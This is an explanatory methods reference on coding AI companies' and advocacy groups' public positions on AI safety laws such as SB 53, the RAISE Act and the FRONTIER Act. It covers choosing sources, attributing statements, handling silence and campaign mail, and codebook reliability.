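# Measuring stakeholder positions on AI safety policy from public statements

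## What a policy position is and where stakeholders state it

AI safety policy consists of the laws, executive orders and proposals that govern how companies build and release powerful AI systems. Companies, trade associations, advocacy groups, academics and private individuals say what they want from it in testimony at hearings, comments to government agencies, letters about particular bills and statements to the press. A *stakeholder* is a person or organisation that has an interest in a policy and takes part in the debate on it. Political scientists have methods for turning these statements into data, so that researchers can count the stakeholders for and against a proposal, place each on a scale from lax to strict regulation, and see whose position has changed.

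Whether AI companies support regulation, and how much, depends on which company, proposal, statement and date one has in mind. In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, openly called for licensing of the most powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank. In 2024 the industry heavily resisted a California bill on the same kind of model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later offered legislators its own proposal, which would require only the largest developers to disclose their safety practices.

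The date of a statement can matter even over a few weeks. On 4 June 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives released a draft AI law that included *preemption*, meaning that the federal law would override state laws on the same subject. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preempting state laws a "generational mistake". In July the same two members introduced a revised bill, and the group titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Nothing suggests that the group had changed its mind, but the text had changed, so a June record listing the group as opposed to the bill was out of date by August.

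### Position, preference, frame, salience and influence

A *policy item* is one specific proposal that a stakeholder can support or oppose, and a *position* is what the stakeholder publicly says it wants done about that item. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the June draft for its focus on catastrophic risk and opposed its preemption clause. His press statement contains two positions, and recording it only as for or against "the bill" would lose at least one of them.

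Items need to be narrow because one label can cover several proposals. The revised House bill, the FRONTIER Act, contains two kinds of mandatory audit, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). Large developers would undergo a yearly audit of whether they comply with the rules on safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The very largest would also have to retain a licensed outside body to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. A company could accept the yearly audit but oppose the outside judgement, and "supports audits" would then describe its position poorly.

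Claims about facts or law are not positions either, though they often hint at one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the Federal Trade Commission that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law". Someone who wanted preemption could agree with that and ask Congress to preempt state law instead. EPIC's president, Alan Butler, did state a position when he called a presidential order against state AI laws "exactly the opposite of what our country needs right now". Both remarks appear in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

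A *preference* is what the stakeholder actually wants, which nobody outside the organisation can observe directly. A company that asks for licensing may want it, may expect a licence to burden smaller rivals more, or may ask because it doubts that Congress will ever pass the law. Its statement would read the same in each case. CSIS makes a related point that a company that endorses a light-touch framework does not necessarily want to do as little as possible on safety, and may just want to keep the decisions in its own hands. Researchers can identify positions from public statements, but they need further evidence, such as what the same company lobbies for in private, to infer preferences.

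A *frame* is the way a statement presents an issue, as distinct from what it asks for. President Trump wrote in November 2025 that the country must have one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", a line that Jung (2026) quotes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Carson said that the June draft turns the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. Both statements are about preemption, and in these cases frame and position happen to go together, but they don't always. In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the House bill, called for "floor preemption", under which weaker state laws would give way and more protective ones would stand. A reader who assumed that people who say "floor" oppose preemption would misread her position.

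*Salience* is how much a stakeholder cares about an item. Americans for Responsible Innovation issued a statement on preemption and also paid for an advertising campaign in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Another group might hold the same position but mention it only once, in a comment letter. A list of positions would not show this difference.

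A stakeholder has *influence* if it gets its way partly because of its own efforts. New York's legislators first included a duty to hire outside evaluators in their bill on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The duty met fierce opposition, and the signed text omits it. Illinois put a similar duty into law in 2026. An opponent of outside evaluation who said the same thing in both states would have gotten their way only in New York, so a stakeholder's position alone cannot show its influence. Even the New York result is only suggestive, since legislators drop clauses for many reasons.

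### The laws and bills that come up again and again

California's SB 1047, introduced by Senator Scott Wiener, was the most demanding of the state proposals. It would have placed obligations on model developers, companies that rent out computing power, and auditors, and it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely (a "kill switch"). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

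Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, requires much less. Developers of frontier models must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. For a few weeks in the summer of 2025, the bill also required developers to hire an outside evaluator, but the final text only requires them to disclose whether they used one.

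New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter than SB 53 and ended up close to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026. *The new frontier*, a commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the amendment brought New York "neatly into alignment with California". The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

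Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315, which resembles the California and New York laws but adds a yearly independent audit for large developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement starts in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act, which dates from July 2024, covers far more ground than any of these. It sorts AI systems by risk, from banned practices such as social scoring down to systems it does not regulate, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. That chapter has applied since August 2025, and most of the rest since 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, in part because the technical standards were late. Those rules now take effect in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline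 its research service updated in October 2026.

In the United States the largest open question is federal preemption of state AI laws. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025 and dropped it. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard that would still let states enforce general child-protection laws. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws by implication. None of these measures is a statute, and the state laws above still stood at the start of December 2026.

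Most of the drafts in Congress that would change this are from 2026. In June, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which drops much of the earlier draft. It would require safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, and it would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of that clause. On 19 November Trahan published another revision, which includes the "floor preemption" described above.

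Senators have been negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the draft combined a legal duty of care for AI companies, a government power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws. That same month Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described the talks as the most likely route to a law that year, though a difficult one. No such law had passed by the end of November. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a House that Democrats will control. In a record of positions, a letter about "the FRONTIER Act" needs a date beside it, because the July and November texts differ on the clause that most of the letters are about.

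### Who wants positions measured, and what quotations get wrong

Legislators want to know which clause is losing them support. Obernolte said that the sponsors released the June draft "to hear from stakeholders, experts, and the public", but comments on 269 pages are hard to use until they are sorted by clause. Advocates want to find allies, including unlikely ones. Journalists want to summarize an industry's position in a sentence, and often have only an afternoon to work out what it is.

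Researchers make similar claims, sometimes on indirect evidence. CSIS, for example, writes that the kill switch does not appear to have much support among stakeholders, and notes that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains one. The inference is reasonable, but legislators may leave out a clause because it helped sink an earlier bill, whatever most stakeholders think of it. Counting the stakeholders who took a position for or against the kill switch would test the claim directly.

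People who don't count statements usually rely on memorable quotations instead, which mislead in predictable ways. The simplest is quoting only half of a sentence. In the headline of its July response, Americans for Responsible Innovation said the FRONTIER Act was better than the earlier proposal but still needed critical changes. Quoting only the first half would make the group look like a supporter, and quoting only the second would make it look like an opponent, when it is a critic that wants the bill fixed. Many stakeholders in this debate hold roughly this kind of position, and how to code them is a separate problem.

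Quotations are also selected before readers see them. People repeat "generational mistake" because it is vivid, and hardly anyone repeats "requires critical changes", so a reader who relies on the most memorable quotations will think the debate is more polarised than it is. Press releases from a bill's sponsors make it look less polarised, because sponsors have every reason to print supportive statements, even qualified ones, and no reason to print hostile ones. The statements released with the FRONTIER Act, which Capitol Releases reproduces, include one from Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. Purser called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" and said in the next sentence that the text still needed improvements.

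### From statements to data

Measuring positions takes five steps, which the rest of this reference covers in order. The researcher first collects statements, deciding which kinds to include and who is speaking when, for example, a trade association writes on behalf of its members. People or language models then code each statement, assigning it to categories under a *codebook* of written rules. The researcher can then combine the coded positions into a *scale*, a line on which stakeholders with similar positions are closer together. After checking each of these results, the researcher interprets them, asking what the positions reveal about preferences and whether a stakeholder's lobbying matches its public statements.

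Checking a measure means assessing its reliability and validity. *Reliability* is the degree to which different coders, or repeated runs of the same program, give the same result. If one coder marks the July statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation as support and another marks it as opposition, reliability is poor, and the codebook probably lacks a rule for qualified statements. *Validity* is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Suppose a program scores each stakeholder's support for strict safety law by counting how often the word "safety" appears in its letters. The program is perfectly reliable because it returns the same score every time, but it is not valid, because a company writing to oppose SB 1047 could easily use the word as often as Senator Wiener did.

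## Choosing the statements and deciding who is speaking

Careful coding cannot make up for a poor collection of statements. Testimony alone comes mostly from people whom a committee wanted to hear, and press releases alone cover only the subjects that speakers chose to raise. The choice of statements also affects later steps, including coding. Bunea, Ibenskas and Binderkrantz (2017), in *Estimating interest groups' policy positions through content analysis*, compared human and automated coding of lobbying documents in the European Union, and argued that the choice of method should depend on the features of the documents.

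### What each source contains and whom it misses

| Source | Who speaks | Who chooses the questions | How specific the text is | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments to agencies | Anyone who hears of the request and writes in | The agency, though commenters can ignore its questions | Often clause by clause from organisations, often one general view from individuals | People and small groups that don't follow agency notices |
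| Closed-question consultations | Anyone who fills in the form | The agency, which also writes the possible answers | The same items for everyone, with little room for conditions | The same people, plus any view that fits none of the answers |
| Written testimony | Witnesses, and groups that send in a text | The committee picks the topic and the author picks the points | High, sometimes bill by bill | Groups without policy staff |
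| Oral testimony | Witnesses whom a committee invites | Committee members | Uneven, but members can press a witness on points the written text avoids | Anyone whom neither party wants to hear |
| Registered positions and letters on bills | Organisations that follow the bill | The bill's text | A registered position gives the exact bill but often no reasons; a letter usually gives both | Groups that don't lobby in that legislature |
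| Press statements, blog posts, executives' posts | Anyone with an audience | The speaker | Usually low | Stakeholders that would rather not take a side in public |

Anyone can comment on an agency's consultation, but the mix of people who do varies a lot. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, counted who answered three government consultations on AI. In 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA asked about models whose weights anyone can download. Of the 326 comments it received, 241 came from individuals, 30 from firms and 9 from trade associations. Australia published 447 submissions to its consultation, of which only 161 came from individuals. "Most commenters want X" would therefore mostly describe individuals in the American case and mostly organisations in the Australian one. Of the American individuals, 81 gave no name, and these anonymous commenters strongly favoured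 open-source AI. A researcher who dropped anonymous comments because they are hard to classify would understate the support for open models in the comments.

With closed questions, every respondent answers the same items and the researcher has less text to interpret. The European Commission used them in its consultation on its 2020 White Paper on AI. But the agency chooses the issues and the possible answers in advance, for example when it asks whether rules should apply only to "high-risk" systems or to all systems.

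Congressional testimony is the most heavily selected source. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You), which uses data on 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018, describes the committee's chair as the gatekeeper, though the minority party may call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. At the House hearing on preemption in September 2025, all three Republican witnesses argued for preempting state AI laws and the Democratic side defended state safeguards, according to *AI Hearings* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin. Counting the witnesses on each side of that hearing would mostly measure how many witnesses each party could call.

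Ban and colleagues also found that committees invite think tanks and universities at higher rates when they are not considering a bill, and trade associations and labour unions at higher rates when they are. As Congress moves from exploratory hearings on AI to hearings on particular bills, the testimony will probably contain more industry and union positions, even if nobody has changed their mind.

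Witnesses also need to be classified carefully. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) covers six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, at which industry was heavily represented. Leach classified Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, both professors, as belonging to both academia and the tech industry. Another researcher could easily have classified them only as academics and found a smaller industry share. The totals need checking too, because Leach reports that 21 people testified but elsewhere counts industry representatives as ten of sixteen participants.

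Written testimony can be much more precise than spoken remarks at a hearing. The New York City Council held a hearing on a package of AI bills on 5 October 2026, and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business association, published its testimony three weeks later. In that testimony, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) opposed whistleblower bounties and lawsuits by private parties, but supported protections for employees who report safety concerns in good faith. Tomkowitz also expressed concern about mandatory third-party validation before an AI system goes on sale and proposed a narrower replacement.

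Press statements tend to come out when the speaker has something good to announce. On 9 January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026), a child advocacy group, announced with OpenAI that both supported the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, a California ballot measure on chatbots and children. In the previous legislative session, OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. OpenAI would therefore appear to support child-safety rules in a dataset of press releases alone, but to oppose them in a dataset of that session's lobbying alone. Both records could be correct, because the ballot measure and the bill differ. A dataset should therefore record the date, the version of the text and the source type for every position, and ideally include at least two source types for each stakeholder.

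### From 13,698 comments to 2,664

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a University of Washington study, examines the evidence commenters bring to US regulators. It is a good model for building a *corpus*, the fixed set of texts that a study analyses, because it documents what was excluded. The researchers searched the Federal Register, the government's journal of rules and notices, for eight terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "open model weights", and got 208 results. They kept only the *dockets*, the files an agency opens for a proposed rule or a request for information, that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. That left 40 dockets from ten agencies. After a freedom-of-information request for 146 comments that were not public, they had 13,698 comments.

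The rule about responses affects whose comments are in the data. Tran and colleagues reasoned that a response shows the agency took the comments seriously. But an agency may abandon a request because the comments were hostile, and those comments then never enter the corpus.

The team removed attachments shorter than two pages because earlier research had found little substance in them. This was by far the largest cut, excluding 10,452 comments, or 76% of the total. Individuals wrote 8,327 of these. The team had no information on who wrote the other 2,125, which had a median length of 113 words.

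Excluding short statements is reasonable in a study of citations, since people rarely cite research in 113 words. A study of positions should not copy this rule, because a position can be clear in seven words, as in "Please don't override my state's AI law." The rule would also drop a small company's one-page letter endorsing its trade association's comments.

The remaining exclusions removed 582 more comments. Some files, such as spreadsheets and images, contained little or no text that a program could extract. These may include scanned or photographed copies of signed letters, some of which text-recognition software could recover. The team also kept only the first attachment of each submission, after checking all 165 submissions that had several and finding that the extra files were mostly copies or supporting material. This works for most commenters, but it would miss an association's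 position paper if the first attachment were a short cover letter.

The last group was mass-campaign mail. Within each docket the team removed identical comments and then compared every remaining pair with a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − (insertions + deletions) / (combined length of the two texts)

The team flagged pairs that scored above 0.90. Two comments of 1,000 characters each would therefore count as duplicates if turning one into the other took fewer than 200 character insertions and deletions, the equivalent of replacing about 100 characters. In one such pair, an animation artist and a small-business owner sent almost the same complaint that AI companies had used creators' work without consent or pay. The team reviewed 40 of the identical pairs and all 47 near-identical ones by hand, and judged the threshold appropriate. There were probably so few near-identical pairs because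 the length rule had already removed most campaign mail.

The filtered comments come from a very different population than the original ones. Individuals wrote at least 60% of the original 13,698 comments, but businesses are the largest group in the final 2,664, with 709. The filters may also have removed every comment from some dockets, since the main statistical model covers only 26 of the 40.

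Tran and colleagues then sorted commenters into six types: individuals, businesses, trade associations and coalitions, civil society organisations, universities and government bodies. A language model researched each organisation's name and chose a code from the federal government's list of industries, and the team mapped the codes to types. A subsidiary received its parent's code, so that DeepMind and Google would not count as unrelated companies. In a check of 100 organisations, the model was right for 84. The team kept only classifications above a confidence threshold, which 953 of 1,582 organisations passed, and hand-coded those that remained unclassified. An error rate like this usually makes groups look more alike than they are, so the differences between types may be somewhat larger than the study reports. The errors are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to state the position of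 one named organisation.

In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. Universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies about 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Individuals cited about 40% fewer sources than businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources over three times as often as businesses, but research at about the same rate. More than half of the organisations cited their own work at least once, and 38 of them, about 5%, produced 55% of all self-citations.

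Tran and colleagues found little support, in the comments alone, for the fear that companies will overwhelm regulators with technical information that only companies can supply. They describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who bring varied evidence and so keep options open, and businesses as "issue advocates", who rely more on their own experience and standing. I would be cautious about these labels, as the researchers partly are. They did not examine how commenters used their citations, and they note that companies also have other channels, such as lobbying and the media. They also did not record what each comment asked for, and two comments with the same citations can ask for opposite things.

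### Whose position it is

The safest rule is to assign a statement to whoever signed it and record every other connection in a separate column. If an engineer at Google comments under their own name, the position belongs to the engineer, even if the comment mentions the job. If the comment is on the company's letterhead or contains words such as "on behalf of Google", the position belongs to Google. Sometimes it is impossible to determine afterwards who was speaking. Colombia's science ministry collected 73 responses to its AI consultation on a form designed for individuals, but some respondents indicated that they represented firms. Aaronson and Moreno could not reliably match the comments to people or organisations. Such cases should be recorded as "affiliation unclear".

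A chief executive's post about AI law normally counts as the company's position, because the chief executive can commit the company. The record should still note that the statement was a post, and a formal filing should override it where the two conflict. Attributing other executives' positions to the company requires more caution, especially when they spend their own money. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman has helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns on AI policy. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company has "no corporate affiliation" with the committee, as quoted in the newsletter Obsolete. The committee's positions may interest anyone studying OpenAI, but they should not be recorded as OpenAI's own.

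Trade associations cause the most errors, because researchers copy an association's position to all its members. In early September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, urged Congress to strip three bills on chip exports from the annual defence bill. An ITI spokesperson described opposition to the bills as "the broad consensus position of the ITI membership". Anthropic, then also a member, supported all three. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reports that it quit ITI over the dispute. A researcher who had copied ITI's position to its members that week would have recorded Anthropic as opposing bills it supported.

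A researcher should count an association's position as a member's own only if the member signed the statement or publicly endorsed it. Otherwise, the researcher can record the position as inherited (for example, "inherited from ITI"), with a date, and leave it out of the main counts. Any direct statement by the member replaces the inherited one. Inherited positions are worth recording because companies may leave some of the arguing to their associations, as the citation patterns in the University of Washington study suggest. The researcher can then run the analysis with and without them. If the result changes, the finding depends on a guess about what members think.

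Assigning a position to "the industry" is even less safe. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a split over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. There is no single industry position to record on that item.

Signers of a coalition letter endorse only what the letter requests. In March 2026, the civil liberties group EPIC joined child safety advocates and others in a letter urging OpenAI to withdraw the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act (EPIC, 2026). EPIC's announcement gave several reasons, including that the measure would limit families' ability to sue. Each signer can be coded as wanting the measure withdrawn, but not as holding every view in EPIC's announcement, and certainly not as opposing child-safety rules. Where a letter is published is a poor guide to who signed it.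 CCIA's *SIIA Led Coalition Letter on NYC Council AI Hearing* (2026) is a web page where one trade association posted a letter led by another. The page doesn't name the signers, so the attached file is the one to code, and a program that collected only web pages might credit the letter to CCIA alone.

Sometimes it is unclear who is behind a coalition. Several groups supported the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which backed the same California measure, without realising that OpenAI was funding the coalition, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which relied on reporting by the San Francisco Standard. OpenAI had publicly announced its own support for the measure, and its role in the coalition appeared in a state filing. In OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), filed with the state of California, the coalition's name includes the words "sponsored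 by OpenAI". Checking such filings takes a few minutes for each coalition. The groups that joined did take a position, so their support stays in the data, with a note that they may not have known who was paying.

### Recording silence

Most stakeholders say nothing about most items. Coding this silence as neutrality is wrong, because a group may lack the staff to comment, leave commenting to its association, or hold a strong view that it would rather not defend in public. Silence can also be mistaken for opposition. Anthropic was the only major company that did not directly sign a July 2026 letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download, but Curi's article links to coverage in which chief executive Dario Amodei says the company is not opposed.

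Silence can also bias the results, because stakeholders on one side may be more likely to speak than those on the other. Suppose that 60 of 100 companies privately oppose a bill and 40 support it. If half of the opponents speak up but only a tenth of the supporters do, the record shows 30 companies against and 4 in favour, so opposition looks like 88% instead of 60%. If a share *p* opposes the bill, and opponents speak with probability *a* and supporters with probability *b*, the share of opponents among those who speak will be on average about *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). This equals *p* only if both sides are equally likely to speak (or if everyone is on one side). There is little reason to expect equal rates, since people who stand to lose something from a bill are usually more motivated to write letters about it.

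The researcher usually doesn't know *a* and *b*, but can calculate the extremes. In the example, if all 66 silent companies supported the bill, opposition would be 30%, and if they all opposed it, 96%. This is a wide range, and the 34 statements alone cannot show which side has the majority. Instead of one blank cell, a dataset needs separate codes for different kinds of missing position:

- the stakeholder had no opportunity to speak, for example because no committee invited it;
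- it may have spoken privately, as with the 63 submissions that Australia received but did not publish;
- it commented on the bill but not on this item;
- it could have commented and did not;
- it explicitly declared itself neutral.

Only the last of these is a position. The researcher should leave the others out of any average and report how many there are.

### Mass campaigns and machine-written comments

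An organised campaign can produce thousands of comments from one template, and language models have made it easy to make each one look different. In what may have been such a case, a California air-quality agency received more than 20,000 comments against proposed clean-heating rules before its board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 in June 2025, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. A public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired an advocacy software firm to deliver the emails. Planning Magazine reported that the agency asked about 175 of the senders whether they had written, and that three of the five who replied said they had not. Government Technology reported that the agency considered this too few responses to draw a definitive conclusion. Five replies are indeed too few to show what share of the comments was fake, but three denials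 are enough to justify a larger check.

This case concerned heating, but the method would work just as well on an AI bill. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark of AI-assisted policy feedback, used models to write comments on 558 federal dockets from the perspective of seven kinds of stakeholder, including industry, labour, advocacy groups and individuals. It prompted the models to use each group's typical concerns and vocabulary. If a comment sounds like a nurse or a small-business owner, that is now weak evidence that one wrote it. Programs that guess a commenter's type from the text alone have become less reliable for the same reason.

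Deleting every comment that a detector flags as machine-written is a bad solution. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), a pilot study of public documents, summarizes earlier research showing that detectors fail when someone paraphrases or translates the text, and that they can wrongly flag some groups of authors more often than others. A more reliable method estimates what share of a whole collection language models have substantially modified, without judging individual texts. Researchers who applied it to reviews for AI conferences estimated a share of 6.5% to 16.9%. A study of comments could report a similar estimate alongside its results. Machine-written comments can also express real positions. A shop owner who asks a chatbot to draft a letter, agrees with it and sends it holds the position in the letter. It is more important to know whether a real person or organisation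 chose to send the comment, which requires contacting the sender or checking their identity in some way.

Whether to count commenters or distinct arguments depends on what the researcher wants to know. Comments are a poor measure of public opinion, even when all of them are genuine, because commenters are self-selected. The number of identical letters is therefore weak evidence of what the public thinks, though it gives some indication of the issue's salience and the organiser's resources. To map who supports and opposes a proposal, it makes sense to count each organisation once, however many letters it sends. To find out what objections a law must answer, one copy of each argument is enough, and an argument made by a single commenter can matter as much as one submitted 20,000 times.

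Deleting all campaign mail, as Tran and colleagues did, would lose information that a study of positions needs. It is better to keep one copy of each template with the number of senders and, if known, the organiser. The animation artist and the small-business owner would then count as two senders and one argument, and a researcher could use either number.

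## Writing a codebook and coding statements by hand

Coders read each collected statement and record what its author wants on each policy item. Without a codebook, two careful readers of the same letter can reach different answers and have no way to find out why. This has happened with two public records of what AI companies want from safety law.

### Splitting the debate into policy items

A vague codebook item can make a stakeholder seem to change position more often than it did. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged senators in 2023 to adopt federal licensing and outside audits. In 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity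 incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's AI transparency law, for instance by requiring developers to monitor new models for dangerous behaviour during training. If the item is "supports AI regulation", OpenAI seems to have reversed itself twice, but with a separate item for each policy the only clear reversal is on government approval, because the 2026 request concerned a different duty.

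Five narrower items can replace the vague one. The third column lists statements that sound relevant but that coders should not count.

| Item | What it proposes | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Developers above a stated size must hire an outside body to check their safety practices | A company's promise to have its own practices audited |
| Incident reporting | Developers must report defined safety incidents to a government office by a deadline | A company's voluntary reports on misuse of its models |
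| Release approval | Developers need government permission before they release a model | A request that the law make developers monitor models in training |
| Liability | Courts can make developers pay for harm that their models cause | Support for fines on developers that fail to publish a required document |
| Preemption | A federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject | A remark that federal law is the best place for AI safety rules |

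The liability exclusion matters for SB 53. Nolan (2025) explained in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* that the law concentrates on transparency and leaves liability aside, although it includes civil penalties for companies that don't comply. A company's endorsement of SB 53 therefore doesn't show whether it thinks people harmed by a model should be able to sue.

The preemption exclusion matters for the same law. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it said it would rather have the federal government address frontier AI safety than "a patchwork of state regulations", and added that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". A company can prefer a federal law and still want state laws to stand until one exists, or even afterwards. Coders who treated the word "patchwork" as enough evidence of support for preemption would record Anthropic as wanting it, based on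 the same document in which it endorsed a state law.

An item is narrow enough when an informed stakeholder would be unlikely to support one half and oppose the other. Having too many items is better than having too few, because a researcher can merge two narrow items in a few minutes but has to reread every document to split a broad one. Each bill also needs its own item, because a stakeholder can accept most of a bill's clauses and still want it vetoed.

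### Choosing the unit of text

Next the researcher decides how much text receives one code. This choice affects the coding of *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to Governor Gavin Newsom. Lehane (2025) asks California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they sign a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or make a safety agreement with a federal agency. He also asks the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger ones can more easily bear. Later in the letter, he describes how hard the Space Race would have been if regulation had hobbled California's aerospace industry.

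Giving the whole letter one code would blend the two requests. Coding every sentence would mean giving the Space Race passage a code even though it asks for nothing, and stakeholders who write longer letters would contribute more data.

A good compromise is one code per item per document. The coder reads the entire letter and fills in one row for each item it addresses, so Lehane's letter produces two rows. A request that a writer makes five times still gets only one row, though a separate column can record the number of repetitions as a rough sign of salience. The Space Race passage goes into a column for frames.

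### Defining the categories

For each item, the simplest workable categories are "for", "against", "no position" and "unclear". Conditional positions need their own categories. A definition such as "against: the stakeholder opposes the item" is nearly useless on its own. Coders need examples that belong in the category and examples that only seem to belong.

Some statements are easy to code. OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) is a letter to the senator who wrote California's earlier and stricter AI bill. Its subject line names the bill and ends in "OPPOSE". OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a letter about a bill on children and companion chatbots, has "SUPPORT" in its subject line. Both belong in a codebook as positive examples. They also show that OpenAI can state a position on a named bill when it wants to.

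Negative examples should come from cases that coders are likely to get wrong. After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI told news outlets that it was "pleased to see" a path toward harmonization with the federal government, as Nolan reported. A hurried coder might mark this as support for the bill, but OpenAI said it after the outcome was settled, when criticism would have gained the company little and annoyed the governor. The codebook can treat the bill before the vote and the signed law as separate items. The remark is then mild evidence that OpenAI favoured the law and no evidence of its position on the bill.

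Coders also need to record whether a position is *explicit* or *inferred*. A position is explicit if the stakeholder names the item and says what should happen to it. It is inferred if the coder derives it from something else the stakeholder asked for, and reasonable coders may disagree about whether it follows. Researchers can then run their analysis with and without the inferred positions.

### Training coders and settling disputes

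A draft codebook will have gaps, and the easiest way to find them is to have at least two people code the same 20 or 30 documents and discuss where they differ. The researcher then rewrites the rules, adds the difficult cases as examples, and has the coders try again on new documents until disagreements are rare or at least predictable. These practice documents should not count toward the final reliability figure, because the coders have already discussed them.

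The coders then work without seeing each other's codes. Where possible, someone should first remove the stakeholder's name from the text. OpenAI warned of "a patchwork of state rules" in its online post about Lehane's letter, and Anthropic used nearly the same phrase a month later when it endorsed SB 53. A coder who already thinks of one company as hostile to regulation and the other as friendly may read the two differently. Removing names helps with shorter passages, but it will not always work, since other details in a letter, such as a mention of ChatGPT, can identify the stakeholder.

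If the collection is small, two people should code all of it. If it is large, having both code a random sample is enough to estimate reliability. The researcher calculates agreement from the original codes, before the coders discuss them, because discussion raises agreement. A third person, or the two coders together, then settles each disagreement. The researcher should keep both original codes in the dataset beside the final one. If a disagreement leads to a new rule, someone has to apply it to the documents coded earlier.

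Every code also needs its supporting quotation, with the document, its date and a link. In its November 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute attributed the "patchwork" phrase to OpenAI's letter to Newsom. The phrase comes from the post in which OpenAI (2025) announced the letter a day later, not from the letter itself. Readers can find this small mistake only because the institute printed the quotation and linked to the post. They could not have checked which document the code came from if it had recorded only "supports preemption".

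### Kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of codes on which two coders agree. It can be misleadingly high when one category dominates. Suppose two coders read 100 letters about an unpopular bill, and each marks 95 as against and 5 as for. They agree on 92 letters, but coders who assigned those labels at random, in the same proportions, would agree on about 90.5.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

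κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the two coders' shares for each category, added up across categories. Here it is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coders disagree about most of the letters that either marked as supportive, which are probably the letters the researcher most wants to find.

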